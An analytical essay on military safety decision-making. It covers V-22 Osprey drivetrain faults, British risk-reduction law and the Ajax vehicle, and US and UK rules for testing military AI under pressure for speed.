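A hard clutch engagement begins when a clutch slips and its engine stops driving the rotor. The aircraft automatically transfers the load to the other engine, so both rotors keep turning. Then the clutch suddenly grips again. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with Every Planned V-22 Fix* (2026) describes the result as an enormous spike in torque. Usually the aircraft soon splits the load between both engines again and the crew can land. In the worst case, the shock damages the drive system and the crew loses control.

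Engineers first observed the V-22's clutch problem in 2010 and rated it 1D, a Serious risk, in the military's risk matrix. They redesigned the clutch, tested for faults and updated simulators and emergency procedures. Air Force Times' *Undisclosed number of Ospreys grounded until clutch related part fixed* (2023) reported that the programme office eventually had 24 lines of work on the clutch, including a search through records of 700,000 flight hours. Pilots were told to hover briefly after take-off and check for slipping. But a Navy review published in December 2025 concluded that the programme had no effective safeguard against the worst outcome until 2023 because of an "incomplete understanding" of the failure, according to The Air Current (2025), an aviation news service.

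In June 2022 a hard clutch engagement caused a V-22 crash in California that killed five Marines. The following February the services limited how many hours an input quill assembly could fly. NAVAIR's *V-22 Joint Program Issues Bulletin to Restrict Flights* (2023), from the Navy command that manages the aircraft, attributed the limit to the growing number of hard clutch engagements and continuing engineering analysis. It did not identify a root cause. The programme office told Janes, a defence publisher, that it had confirmed 15 engagements, but withheld the limit and the number of grounded aircraft. Mechanics installed replacements from existing stock, so they had the same design as the parts they replaced.

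The limit seems to have worked. In February 2026 the Marine general David Walsh told Congress that there had been no hard clutch engagements since it took effect (Defense.info, *The HASC V-22 Osprey Hearing*). The old average was fifteen events in 700,000 hours, or one every 47,000 hours, so the fleet would need to fly about 140,000 hours without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen below that average. But the events were becoming more frequent before the limit, so luck is a less likely explanation. If engineers could have seen the link with wear earlier, the same limit might have prevented the 2022 crash, even if nobody knew the full cause.

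### Flawed steel in the gearbox

The V-22 had four fatal crashes in 2022 and 2023, which killed 20 people. Southern Maryland Chronicle's *NAVAIR affirms Osprey safety* (2025) lists them:

| Crash | Deaths | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, March 2022 | 4 | Pilot error, according to Marine Corps investigators |
| California, June 2022 | 5 | Hard clutch engagement |
| Australia, August 2023 | 3 | Pilot error, according to Marine Corps investigators |
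| Japan, November 2023 | 8 | Gearbox failure |

In the Japan crash, the left gearbox of an Air Force V-22 broke up. Engineering reports suggested that a gear had cracked at an inclusion, an impurity that leaves a weak point in the steel. This fault was far better understood than the clutch fault. The Air Current found that the manufacturer and NAVAIR had known about inclusions since 2011, and that engineers had assessed the danger in 2014, 2020 and 2022.

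Ten gears had already failed in flight because of inclusions. Each time, metal chips in the gearbox triggered a warning and the crew landed safely. By the formula for tests without failures, ten safe landings show with 90 per cent confidence only that a crew would survive such a failure at least 79 per cent of the time, so a crash in one failure out of five was still plausible.

The programme office did not tell crews what its assessments had found. Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, GAO's testimony to Congress, said this had limited the services' chances to change their guidance and training. The manufacturing fault dated from 2006, but WTOP's *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years* (2025) reported that officials did not formally accept the risk until March 2024. That month the services ended a fleet-wide grounding that had begun after the Japan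 crash.

Another gear failed in November 2024, although its steel had met every specification, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Impurities in Metal Gear Led to CV-22 Mishap; Crew Actions Mitigated Damage*. The crew landed safely. Investigators found that most of these failures happen early in a gear's life, so the programme put extra restrictions on aircraft with new gears. Removing old parts, the remedy used for the clutch, would have put more new gears into service and could have caused more failures.

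The permanent remedy is purer steel, melted three times instead of twice. A December 2024 assessment seen by The Air Current estimated that it would cut failures from inclusions by 85 per cent but leave the risk of a catastrophe above one per million flight hours. The original risk must therefore have been at least 6.7 per million hours, or one catastrophe every 150,000 hours. The fleet has had one such crash, which suggests that this estimate may be too high.

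Walsh told Congress that every V-22 would have new gearboxes by 2027. The first went into aircraft in January 2026, and the manufacturer was delivering 12 a month. The fleet had 429 aircraft in June 2025 and each needs two gearboxes, so replacing them all would take about six years at that pace. The Navy review's date of 2033 looks more realistic unless deliveries speed up. The services expect to start fielding a redesigned input quill assembly in late 2027.

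### The reviews of December 2025

On 12 December 2025, GAO and the Navy both released reviews of the V-22. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) found 28 unresolved risks specific to the aircraft's systems, all rated Serious or Medium. Their median age was about nine years, and 17 had been open for 6 to 14 years.

In a different count, the Navy listed 12 potentially catastrophic risks for the V-22 at level 1D and 16 at the less likely level 1E. No other Navy aircraft had as many at 1D. Six of those 12 hazards had already occurred, in 74 events, three of them catastrophic. The V-22's potentially catastrophic risks had been unresolved for more than 10 years on average, compared with six for the Navy's other aircraft, according to Newsday (2025).

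Accidents had also become more common. Moldafsky reported these rates of serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours:

| Service | 2015–2022 | 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps | 8.58 | 13.93 |
| Air Force | 50.58 | 88.74 |

Old faults in the aircraft explain only part of this. Of 242 causes that investigators recorded for serious accidents, 138 were human errors in operating the aircraft and 73 were failures of its parts. Laird (2025) argues in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* that the V-22's long-run accident record is close to the middle for American military aircraft, and that poor funding, weaker training and strained maintenance are raising accident rates across many fleets. GAO's figures include less severe accidents and cover a shorter period, so they are partly compatible with Laird's claim. Neither an average record nor a shortage of mechanics explains why known risks went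 unresolved for nine years.

Officials gave GAO more ordinary reasons: engineering solutions were difficult, funding priorities shifted, and three services with fleets of very different sizes had to agree on what to repair first. The Navy had considered a major upgrade in 2015 but did not proceed. NAVAIR declared the aircraft airworthy "under established controls" and accepted 32 recommendations. The services created a joint leadership forum and began planning the upgrade again. In July 2026, all five of GAO's recommendations were still open.

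### Whether grounding is the safer choice

The military justifies flying aircraft with unexplained faults by arguing that grounding them also creates risks. Lyon told Congress that the danger to F-22 pilots "is measured against mission priorities and probabilities of success". General Gregory Martin, who chaired the Scientific Advisory Board's study, said the return to flight was meant to restore a critical combat capability while investigators kept looking for the cause. NAVAIR (2025) likewise called the V-22 integral to American operations.

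Grounding can also make later flights more dangerous, because crews lose practice. GAO found that a shortage of available V-22s had already limited training and raised safety risks. This is a reason to keep groundings short, but a weaker reason to postpone repairs, since unreliable aircraft spend much of their time on the ground anyway. Between 2020 and 2024, only about half of the Navy's and Air Force's V-22s were fit to fly missions at any given time.

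The argument also does not justify keeping crews uninformed. The V-22 programme could have told pilots in 2014 that a chip warning might mean a cracked gear, without grounding any aircraft. After the F-22 was grounded, the Air Force at least told its pilots that the cause was unknown and gave them a way to detect the symptoms.

### Whether the rival made the difference

If a requirement to beat rivals were the main reason for tolerating unexplained faults, the Air Force should have been more tolerant of the F-22's than the services were of the V-22's. The opposite happened:

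| | F-22 oxygen | V-22 clutch | V-22 gears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault recognised | 2008 | 2010 | 2011 |
| First fleet-wide restriction aimed at the fault | January 2011 | February 2023 | December 2023 |
| Deaths attributed to the fault | None | 5 | 8 |
| Permanent remedy | Planned for all aircraft by mid-2014 | From late 2027 | From January 2026 |

The V-22 shows that armed forces can tolerate a dangerous fault for years even when they have no rival aircraft to outperform. The lack of a substitute seems to have been reason enough. The Marines had no other aircraft that could land like a helicopter and match the V-22's speed and range, so every restriction on its use took away a capability they could not replace.

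The comparison has limits. The F-22 was also hard to replace, yet the Air Force grounded it, perhaps because the service controlled the whole fleet and could decide alone. The F-22's fault affected pilots in a similar way each time, so a pattern appeared within three years. The V-22's clutch failed about once in 47,000 hours and usually did no lasting harm. The F-22's vest, filter and back-up oxygen were also much cheaper and simpler to change than the gearboxes of more than 400 V-22s.

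The F-22's performance requirements made it less safe at the design stage, when the designers removed the back-up oxygen to save weight. Two decades of staff cuts then made the consequences harder to foresee. Once pilots began to fall ill, the Air Force shortened the grounding because it wanted the aircraft available, but it still stopped flying its most capable fighter when it could not explain what was wrong.

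## Britain's risk-reduction duty, the Ajax vehicle and military AI rules

American rules let an official of sufficient rank accept a known risk, and many of the V-22's risks then stayed unresolved for years. British rules are stricter, requiring a risk to life to be both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Even a small risk breaks the rule if the employer could easily have reduced it.

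### How much reduction is enough

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that employers must keep reducing a risk until the money, time and trouble of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies the test to almost every British employer, and an employer in court has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

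The Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace regulator, added outer limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It suggested that workers should not normally face a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year, and that a risk below 1 in a million a year usually needs no further work. The upper limit resembles an absolute standard. Between the two limits, the employer must keep reducing the risk until the next step would cost far more than the added safety justifies.

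The British duty and the American matrix could lead to different decisions about the imaginary coastal missile. Without a shielded connector and a lock on the igniter, an army with 5,000 missiles should expect one accidental ignition. If that ignition would kill two people, and officials value preventing a death at about £2 million, preventing it is worth about £4 million. For risks to workers, the regulator's guidance on cost-benefit analysis mentions spending up to three times the benefit. On that basis, the army should fit the connector and lock unless they cost more than about £12 million in total, or £2,400 a missile. Under the American matrix, an official could accept the Serious risk and leave the missiles as they were.

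Delay also counts as a sacrifice. With a factor of three, the harm from waiting must be three times as large as the break-even rule requires before a buyer may stop testing. If going without the missile leads to 0.8 deaths a month because the rival is close, the army could spend up to 7.5 months fitting the remedy, compared with 2.5 months under the break-even rule. If the rival is distant and the figure is 0.2 deaths a month, the army could spend up to 30 months, compared with 10. The British duty therefore allows more time for safety work than the break-even rule does, but a more threatening rival still shortens that time.

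Nobody in the Ministry of Defence has to use a factor of three or count lives this way. Commanders judge whether the military benefit makes a risk tolerable, and two of them can reach different answers about the same vehicle. The defence secretary can also exempt activities from the noise and vibration regulations for national security, and soldiers generally cannot sue over decisions made in combat. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), however, the Supreme Court ruled that this immunity does not automatically cover earlier decisions about equipment and training.

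The ministry names individual officers, called duty holders, who are personally accountable for risks to life in the activities they control. The head of each service is the most senior duty holder, with an operating duty holder below and a delivery duty holder closest to the activity. An officer who cannot make a risk tolerable and ALARP has to stop the activity or refer the decision upwards. The team that buys the equipment supplies the safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in particular conditions. The ministry must obey the 1974 Act, but the regulator can only censure it, not prosecute it, because it is part of the Crown.

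### The Nimrod review

Much of this structure dates from the loss of a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Fuel probably escaped during mid-air refuelling and caught fire on a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

Engineers first fitted the refuelling equipment in a hurry in 1982, when the Nimrods needed more range for the Falklands War, and it later became permanent. The need to fight an adversary therefore helps to explain how the hazard arose, but not why it lasted for another two decades.

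The ministry and its contractor, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 that should have caught the danger. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. The people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of reorganisation and a target to cut logistics costs by 20 per cent for distracting senior officers from airworthiness.

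Haddon-Cave wanted a regulator that was independent of both the people who flew the aircraft and the people who paid for them. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010, and in April 2015 made it part of a new Defence Safety Authority, which also covers land and sea and investigates accidents. This new authority is outside the chain of command but inside the ministry.

### Noise and vibration in the Ajax

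Ajax is a family of six tracked armoured vehicles that General Dynamics builds for the British Army. The main version carries a 40-millimetre cannon and scouts ahead of other forces. It replaces reconnaissance vehicles that the Army planned to retire in 2014 but kept until 2023. *The Ajax programme* (2022), from Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, reported that the Ministry of Defence had missed two dates for bringing Ajax into service, July 2020 and June 2021. By then, soldiers testing the vehicle had complained of excessive noise and vibration.

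British regulations limit both, whatever the enemy has. For vibration through the seat or floor, the daily limit is equivalent to 1.15 metres per second squared over eight hours. If a vehicle shakes its crew at a level *a*, the longest permitted exposure in hours is

T = 8 × (1.15 ÷ a)².

The crew of a vehicle that vibrates at 2.3 metres per second squared reaches the exposure limit after two hours. The Army can comply with the limit by restricting driving time, but this makes the vehicle less useful in war. The same regulations also require employers to reduce exposure as far as is reasonably practicable, even when it is already below the limit.

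The ministry's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, commissioned a health and safety review, which appeared in December 2021. According to the Ministry of Defence's *The Ajax Lessons Learned Review*, it found failings in how officials had handled concerns raised during the trials, and in the wider procurement system. About 310 people had been exposed to the noise and vibration, though most returned to duty without lasting harm. The review described a culture that gave safety less weight than cost and time, and an Army that tacitly expected soldiers to put up with vibration. The minister told Parliament that a May 2020 report by the Defence Safety Authority, the regulator that Haddon-Cave's work had led to, had raised serious concerns about Ajax but had been retracted and not pursued.

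A second review, by the barrister Clive Sheldon, identified systemic, cultural and institutional problems in 2023, according to UK Defence Journal's *Troubled Ajax armoured vehicle project in recovery*. The Army had begun reliability trials that January and restarted training with the vehicle by August. *Lessons from the Ajax Programme*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, traced the trouble further back, to more than 15 years of unfinished armoured vehicle projects. Government and industry both lost their expertise as a result, and a ministry without its own experts has to rely on what companies tell it.

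### Declared ready, then stopped

In the first week of November 2025 the ministry declared initial operating capability, which cleared a squadron to take the Ajax on operations. The day before, Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, had asked the programme's head, the Army's most senior officers and others for reassurance about safety. Felstead's *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (2026) reports that they told him the problems were in the past. UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures* reports that the words used were "demonstrably safe".

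Just over a week later the Army took 23 of the vehicles to Salisbury Plain for an exercise called Titan Storm. It stopped the exercise after eight days because soldiers were reporting symptoms of noise and vibration injury. Thirty-five soldiers reported symptoms, but two turned out to have unrelated complaints, according to Markson (2026) in *‘Angry is an understatement’*. Pollard halted all training with the Ajax. In December, after another soldier was hurt, he halted trials too.

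Nobody knew the cause when Pollard allowed trials to resume, and investigators had only a partial explanation when deliveries restarted:

| Date | Decision | State of knowledge about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Stop training | Unknown |
| December 2025 | Stop trials | Unknown |
| January 2026 | Withdraw the declaration of readiness and allow trials again | Unknown, with the Army's investigation unfinished |
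| April 2026 | Accept new vehicles again and restart trials in phases | No single cause, and an expert panel still at work |
| By November 2026 | Resume limited training | Several probable causes |

Pollard (2026) told Parliament in April that the Army's investigators had found noise and vibration below the legal limits. They thought the symptoms probably came from a combination of incorrect track tension, loose or missing bolts on the engine deck, cold, poor air inside the vehicle, and differences in training and experience. This list is plausible, but the investigators would also have reported no single cause if there was one and they had missed it. *Ajax Vehicles* (Pollard, 2026) confirmed that by May the panel of outside experts had finished studying the less understood human and environmental factors, and that the ministry was still reviewing its report.

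Resuming trials before finding a cause was reasonable, since investigators needed running vehicles to find one, as they had with the F-22. The conditions were tighter than the F-22's, because the Army was to use only a few closely maintained vehicles and keep the 23 from the exercise away from soldiers. Restarting deliveries is harder to defend on safety grounds, because the ministry planned improvements to air filtration, heating and electrical power and would then have to fit them to more finished vehicles. By September 2026 it had accepted 227 of the 589 vehicles on order, according to the Greek defence journalist Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026) in *Βρετανικό τεθωρακισμένο Ajax*.

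### Why the minister heard that it was safe

A review of the advice to ministers, finished in January 2026, found that officials had accurately called the Ajax safe to operate but had left out the programme's history and the full combined risk they knew about, particularly from vibration. Pollard removed the programme's head.

An official can call each hazard ALARP and still give a minister a false picture of the total risk. For example, ten hazards that each carry a 1 in 5,000 annual risk of death look acceptable individually, but their combined risk is about 1 in 500, twice the suggested limit for workers.

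Jonathan Simcock, an engineering and project specialist, published a longer inquiry on 30 November 2026. It concluded that the Ajax was well short of the quality needed for real operations when the ministry declared it ready. Design and build faults made it unreliable and hard to train on, operate and maintain. Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026) reports that Simcock found no evidence that leaders knowingly hid safety concerns, and that he blamed optimism bias, poor communication and failures of listening and assurance. Lieutenant General Zac Stenning, who commands the Army's land forces, admitted that "we did not listen well enough". Simcock noted that Sheldon had found many of the same shortcomings, although every leader of the programme had since changed.

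The same day, Pollard announced another £2.2 billion for the Ajax, about £3.7 million for each vehicle. Total costs rose to £8.5 billion, according to *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* (Lynch, 2026). Most of the new money pays for support. Pollard said the ministry had always planned this support, but an opposition spokesman said the defence investment plan had not accounted for it.

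### Whether the duty protected the soldiers

The risk-reduction duty worked best after people had been hurt. The Army stopped the exercise, and accident investigators judged its response swift. Pollard then stopped the whole fleet and withdrew the declaration by January. By comparison, the V-22 programme took 13 years to limit the flying hours of a clutch it knew was faulty.

The risk-reduction duty worked badly before the declaration. The £2.2 billion package includes an automatic track tensioner, which would remove one of the suspected causes without relying on a crew to set the tension correctly. The tensioner has not yet passed its trials, but if it is worth buying in 2026, trying it earlier was probably reasonably practicable, in which case the risk in November 2025 was higher than the duty allowed.

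The missing evidence would also have been easy to gather. The problem affected 33 people in eight days during an exercise with 23 vehicles, so a similar exercise before the declaration would very likely have revealed it.

The published findings do not list pressure to match an adversary as a cause of Ajax's problems. The Army's need to replace its old scouting vehicles may have made bad news less welcome, but the 2021 review cited cost and time, and Simcock cited optimism and poor listening. Since the exercise, Pollard has promised to base the next steps on evidence instead of "artificial timelines".

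The most promising reform, copied from aviation, will make one named person in the Army's chain of command responsible for operating the vehicle and another responsible for maintaining it, so that a commander's wish to use it cannot override its upkeep. Haddon-Cave argued for separating such responsibilities in 2009, but the change came to the Army's armoured vehicles only 17 years later, after two rounds of injuries. In June 2026 Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, criticised persistent safety problems with the Ajax, according to a summary of its *Fifth Report* (2026).

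### JSP 936 and the safety of military AI

The ministry extended its approach to artificial intelligence in November 2024 with JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Joint Service Publications (JSPs) are internal rules for the armed forces and the ministry's civilians. JSP 936 covers AI from the first plans to disposal and applies to office software as well as weapons.

JSP 936 leaves existing safety law and regulations in force, so a project whose AI could hurt someone still needs a safety case that covers the AI. Teams must test the system in proportion to its risks and operating conditions, and keep checking it in service because new data or retraining can change its behaviour. Each major part of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to see that projects follow the rules. Teams also assess ethical risks, and projects with more serious risks need approval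 from more senior people, up to ministers.

The directive does not set a maximum error rate for AI. That is sensible for rules that cover both payroll programs and drones, but it means each project team has to justify its own limit. ALARP is also harder to apply to software than to a mechanical fault. Engineers can nearly always collect more data or run another simulation, but they seldom know beforehand how much risk that would remove. A team could therefore test for years or stop after a week and defend either choice as reasonable.

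The duty may give the least protection to the people most at risk from a military AI. The 1974 Act mainly covers work in Great Britain, so civilians near a target abroad depend on the law of armed conflict and the ministry's own policies. British aircrew have a stronger claim on the ministry's care, but no British duty holder controlled the American system that killed the Tornado crew in 2003.

### Ten times more lethal

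The Strategic Defence Review, which the government published in June 2025 and accepted in full, pushes in the other direction. It calls for a tenfold increase in the Army's lethality, largely through drones, software and long-range weapons, and for a "digital targeting web" in 2027 that links sensors to weapons. The threat from Russia is central to its case for urgency, but the tenfold increase is measured against Britain's own army. The goal is therefore not strictly a requirement to outperform an adversary, because the Army could meet it and still fall behind one.

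The review's targets for speed are more likely to affect safety. Under these targets, the ministry would sign contracts for major equipment within two years, for upgrades within one year and for quickly available commercial technology within three months. The review also sets aside 10 per cent of the equipment budget for novel technology. The ministry can still test carefully after signing a contract quickly, and it can insist on a safety case before anyone uses the product. But if a drone maker updates its software every month, testers have a new system to assess each time, and the results of earlier trials only partly apply to it.

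The risk-reduction duty still applies. A duty holder under JSP 936 can refuse an AI system that has not been tested enough, just as the Army's duty holders could have refused the Ajax. But duty holders need to learn about a system's faults to act on them. The Ajax made its crews ill within days, whereas operators of a targeting program that misidentifies one vehicle in a thousand would have no symptoms to report.

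## US military AI guidance and its measures of success

Neither British nor American rules for military AI set a maximum error rate. The current guidance contains many deadlines but hardly any figures for how often a system may be wrong. The American rules, for example, say that the newest commercial AI models should be available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release.

Five documents matter most. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo, dated 9 January, from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. The main rules on testing are older and appear in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, and the department's *Operational Test and Evaluation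 and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for systems that use AI. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, covers military software, including programs that AI helps to write.

Their main demands fall into three groups:

| | Compared with a rival | Independent of any rival | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January memo | Stay ahead of adversaries and update faster than they can adapt | Benchmarks for a model's "objectivity" | New models within 30 days, first project demonstrations within six months |
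| NSPM-11 | "Overmatch", meaning clear superiority | Reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability | Faster purchasing rules within 120 days |
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that work against an enemy who adapts | Unintended attacks at "acceptable levels" | Quick reprogramming to correct faults |
| 2024 manual | Tests against deliberate deception of the AI | Accuracy and similar scores, with pass marks left to each programme | Testing that keeps pace with development |
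| August instruction | "Warfighting dominance" | Human review of AI-written code that affects safety | Time from funding to use |

All the figures are in the last column. Like an absolute standard, a deadline applies whatever the rival does, but meeting it is not evidence that a system works.

### Speed as the test of success

Hegseth's memo describes military AI as a race in which the United States already leads. It starts seven "pace-setting projects", which range from AI agents that help plan campaigns and attacks to a service that gives three million staff access to commercial models. Each had six months to show its first users something that worked. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office must measure how quickly the projects put AI into use and report the results monthly. It also ranks a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team'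 Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth wanted the speed measures to become benchmarks for programmes across the department.

In the memo, Hegseth tells officials that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means that a system pursues the goals its users intend. He may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices, which would make the sentence much less alarming.

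On either reading, the sentence gives the same answer to the break-even question for all seven projects, which include both software that summarises office documents and software that helps to choose targets. That answer is reasonable for summarising documents, because a user can usually correct a bad summary, but it is much harder to defend for choosing targets.

Officials must also weigh risks "as if we were at war". For the imaginary coastal missile, a month of delay led to only 0.2 expected deaths when the rival was distant, because war was unlikely. If war had already begun and a month without the missile meant losing 40 of the 400 lives it could save, no testing could justify the wait, since the suspected fault would kill only 5 people on average. An official who reasons this way in peacetime will always field the weapon at once.

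The lead that Hegseth claims is an argument for caution. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team that is well ahead can take more precautions because its rival is less able to overtake it. If a lead in AI may disappear within months, as Hegseth might reply, the Pentagon needs to know the size of its lead, and none of its speed measures track that. The 30-day limit runs from the date a company releases a model. If an adversary can put the same public model to use in 20 days, the Pentagon will be slower even when it meets its limit.

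In addition to speed, the memo requires the AI office to record how much people use each system and how much it helps their missions. These results will largely decide future funding. The value of these measures for safety depends on what counts as a mission result. Patriot's managers counted interceptions and paid too little attention to missiles fired at the wrong targets. Managers of an AI targeting project could easily make the same mistake.

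### Testing among the barriers

The memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with rules on data sharing, contracting, hiring and permission to run software on military networks. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

Some of these barriers are a real problem. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, found that permission to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, thought the board would help only case by case, once a project was stuck, and proposed a permanent route with several levels of certification.

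Congress requires some testing that the board cannot waive, including operational testing of major weapon programmes before full production. According to Courtney, the defence law for fiscal 2026 also ordered a team to write standards for the performance and testing of AI models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that senators have since backed further rules. But Directive 3000.09 and the 2024 manual are Pentagon policies rather than laws, and a commercial model that the military rents may never count as a major weapon programme. The memo names no tests to drop, so the board's effect on safety depends on which waivers it grants, and the public may not see them.

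The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board. Under Directive 3000.09, the same official oversees developmental tests of autonomous weapons and the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". One person is therefore responsible for both setting limits and clearing obstacles. Congress created the independent operational testing office partly to end a similar conflict of interest.

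### Overmatch and four definitions

NSPM-11 has a relative aim, a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". It also requires that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines each word. A tester would need more than the definitions:

| Property | Meaning in NSPM-11 | What a tester would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Which conditions, and how many failures are too many |
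| Robustness | It maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | How far performance may drop |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue set objectives | How often it may pursue something else |
| Controllability | People can monitor it and take corrective action | How quickly they must be able to stop it |

A president would be unwise to set one error rate for everything from translation software to missiles. NSPM-11 leaves the details to officials, who had 120 days, until 3 October, to send standard test methods to the White House for review. Those methods could include the numbers that NSPM-11 omits, but some may stay classified.

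Competition with adversaries is one of several reasons for the hurry. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites surging demand for AI, and the memorandum blames earlier administrations for excessive bureaucracy and dependence on single suppliers. The memorandum, which followed the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use, also requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a system troops depend on without the government's approval. This requirement could help testers, because a supplier could not quietly replace the version they had tested.

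### What testers must do before fielding

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that select their own targets as well as those that attack only targets an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the directive's first version to November 2012. Under the current version, developers must check hardware and software rigorously, and testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and look for unexpected behaviour. A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for input. These rules apply whichever purchasing route a programme uses.

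With a few exceptions, a weapon that selects its own targets also needs approval from three senior officials before full development and again before fielding. One exception covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify, so a system like the one that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 could skip the senior review, though not the testing. In cases of urgent need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for other weapons, but not the testing requirements.

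After a weapon is fielded, testers must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. If its algorithms change so much that they fall outside the original approval, the weapon needs a new senior review.

The directive tells developers to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that developers need not seek the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never attacking anything. This is sensible, but it lets the rival influence a seemingly absolute standard. If a stronger enemy makes the mission harder, officials can accept more mistakes without breaking the rule, whereas Walske's limits on nuclear accidents did not allow this.

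The 2024 manual explains how to test the AI itself. Testers keep a set of data that the developers never see, including examples unlike those used in training and some deliberately faulty inputs. They then test the model inside the complete system, with people using it, and try to deceive it. Programmes must decide in advance which changes will trigger new tests after fielding. The manual also calls for ways to return to an earlier version if a new one malfunctions.

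But the manual does not cover generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The testing office planned to include them once test methods had matured. The Pentagon's tightest deadline, the 30-day limit, was meant to bring in the leading commercial models, which are generative and so fall outside its main manual on operational testing of AI.

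### The revision due in September 2026

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. By early December there seemed to be no public report of a new version, though the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it. The content of any revision is still unclear.

Parts of the 2023 text are out of date. It requires AI in weapons to follow five ethical principles, including that it be "equitable", but Hegseth declared in January that the days of equitable AI were gone. It also refers developers to the manual for JCIDS, the requirements system the Pentagon has since abolished.

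Outside experts want other changes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for updated definitions of autonomy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. A program that only recommends targets may currently fall outside the directive if officials do not consider it part of a weapon.

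Critics mainly fear that the revision will reduce testing. A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked how the Pentagon would protect them if it shortened testing. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as the centre of a dispute over whether the rules for bombing with AI are strong enough. Publishing the revision might not settle that dispute, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive's reviews to particular weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports.

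### Software that AI helps to write

The August instruction encourages programmers to use AI but tells them to treat the code it produces as "unverified input". Harper (2026) points out in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that they remain fully accountable for this code. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Other AI-written code must go through the same or similar checks as code written by hand.

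If the same AI model writes a program and its tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding and the tests may not catch it, much as a shared guidance fault could make every interceptor in a salvo miss. The instruction partly guards against this by requiring review of AI-written tests as well as code, and by requiring programmers to record which models and versions they used.

The instruction also applies to software that contains AI. Before anyone deploys an AI capability, the responsible organisation must set measurable benchmarks and confirm that the capability meets them, and it must keep monitoring the results afterwards. This is the firmest performance requirement in the 2026 guidance, but each organisation chooses its own benchmarks, so an organisation in a hurry can set easy benchmarks.

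The instruction also emphasises speed. Testing is to run continuously alongside development, with no final gate, and operational testers must accept automated results and data from systems in use if these are realistic enough. The instruction is more cautious about speed measures than Hegseth's memo. It warns that a team's delivery and stability figures can help improve that team's work but are unsuitable for comparing teams, whereas the memo tells officials to rank projects by speed and impact.

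### A new model every 30 days

Suppose an army uses a commercial AI model to label vehicles in drone video as military or civilian, and the company releases a new version every 30 days. The model is generative and only advises an analyst, so the 2024 manual does not apply and Directive 3000.09 may not either. The August instruction does, so the army sets a benchmark of no more than one wrong label per 1,000 vehicles. Its full test plan, which includes trials with analysts, takes 90 days. If the army obeys the 30-day limit, each version has this history:

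| Days after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Testing begins |
| 30 | Analysts start using the version |
| 60 | The next version replaces it |
| 90 | Testers deliver their report |

Every report arrives a month after analysts have stopped using the version it describes.

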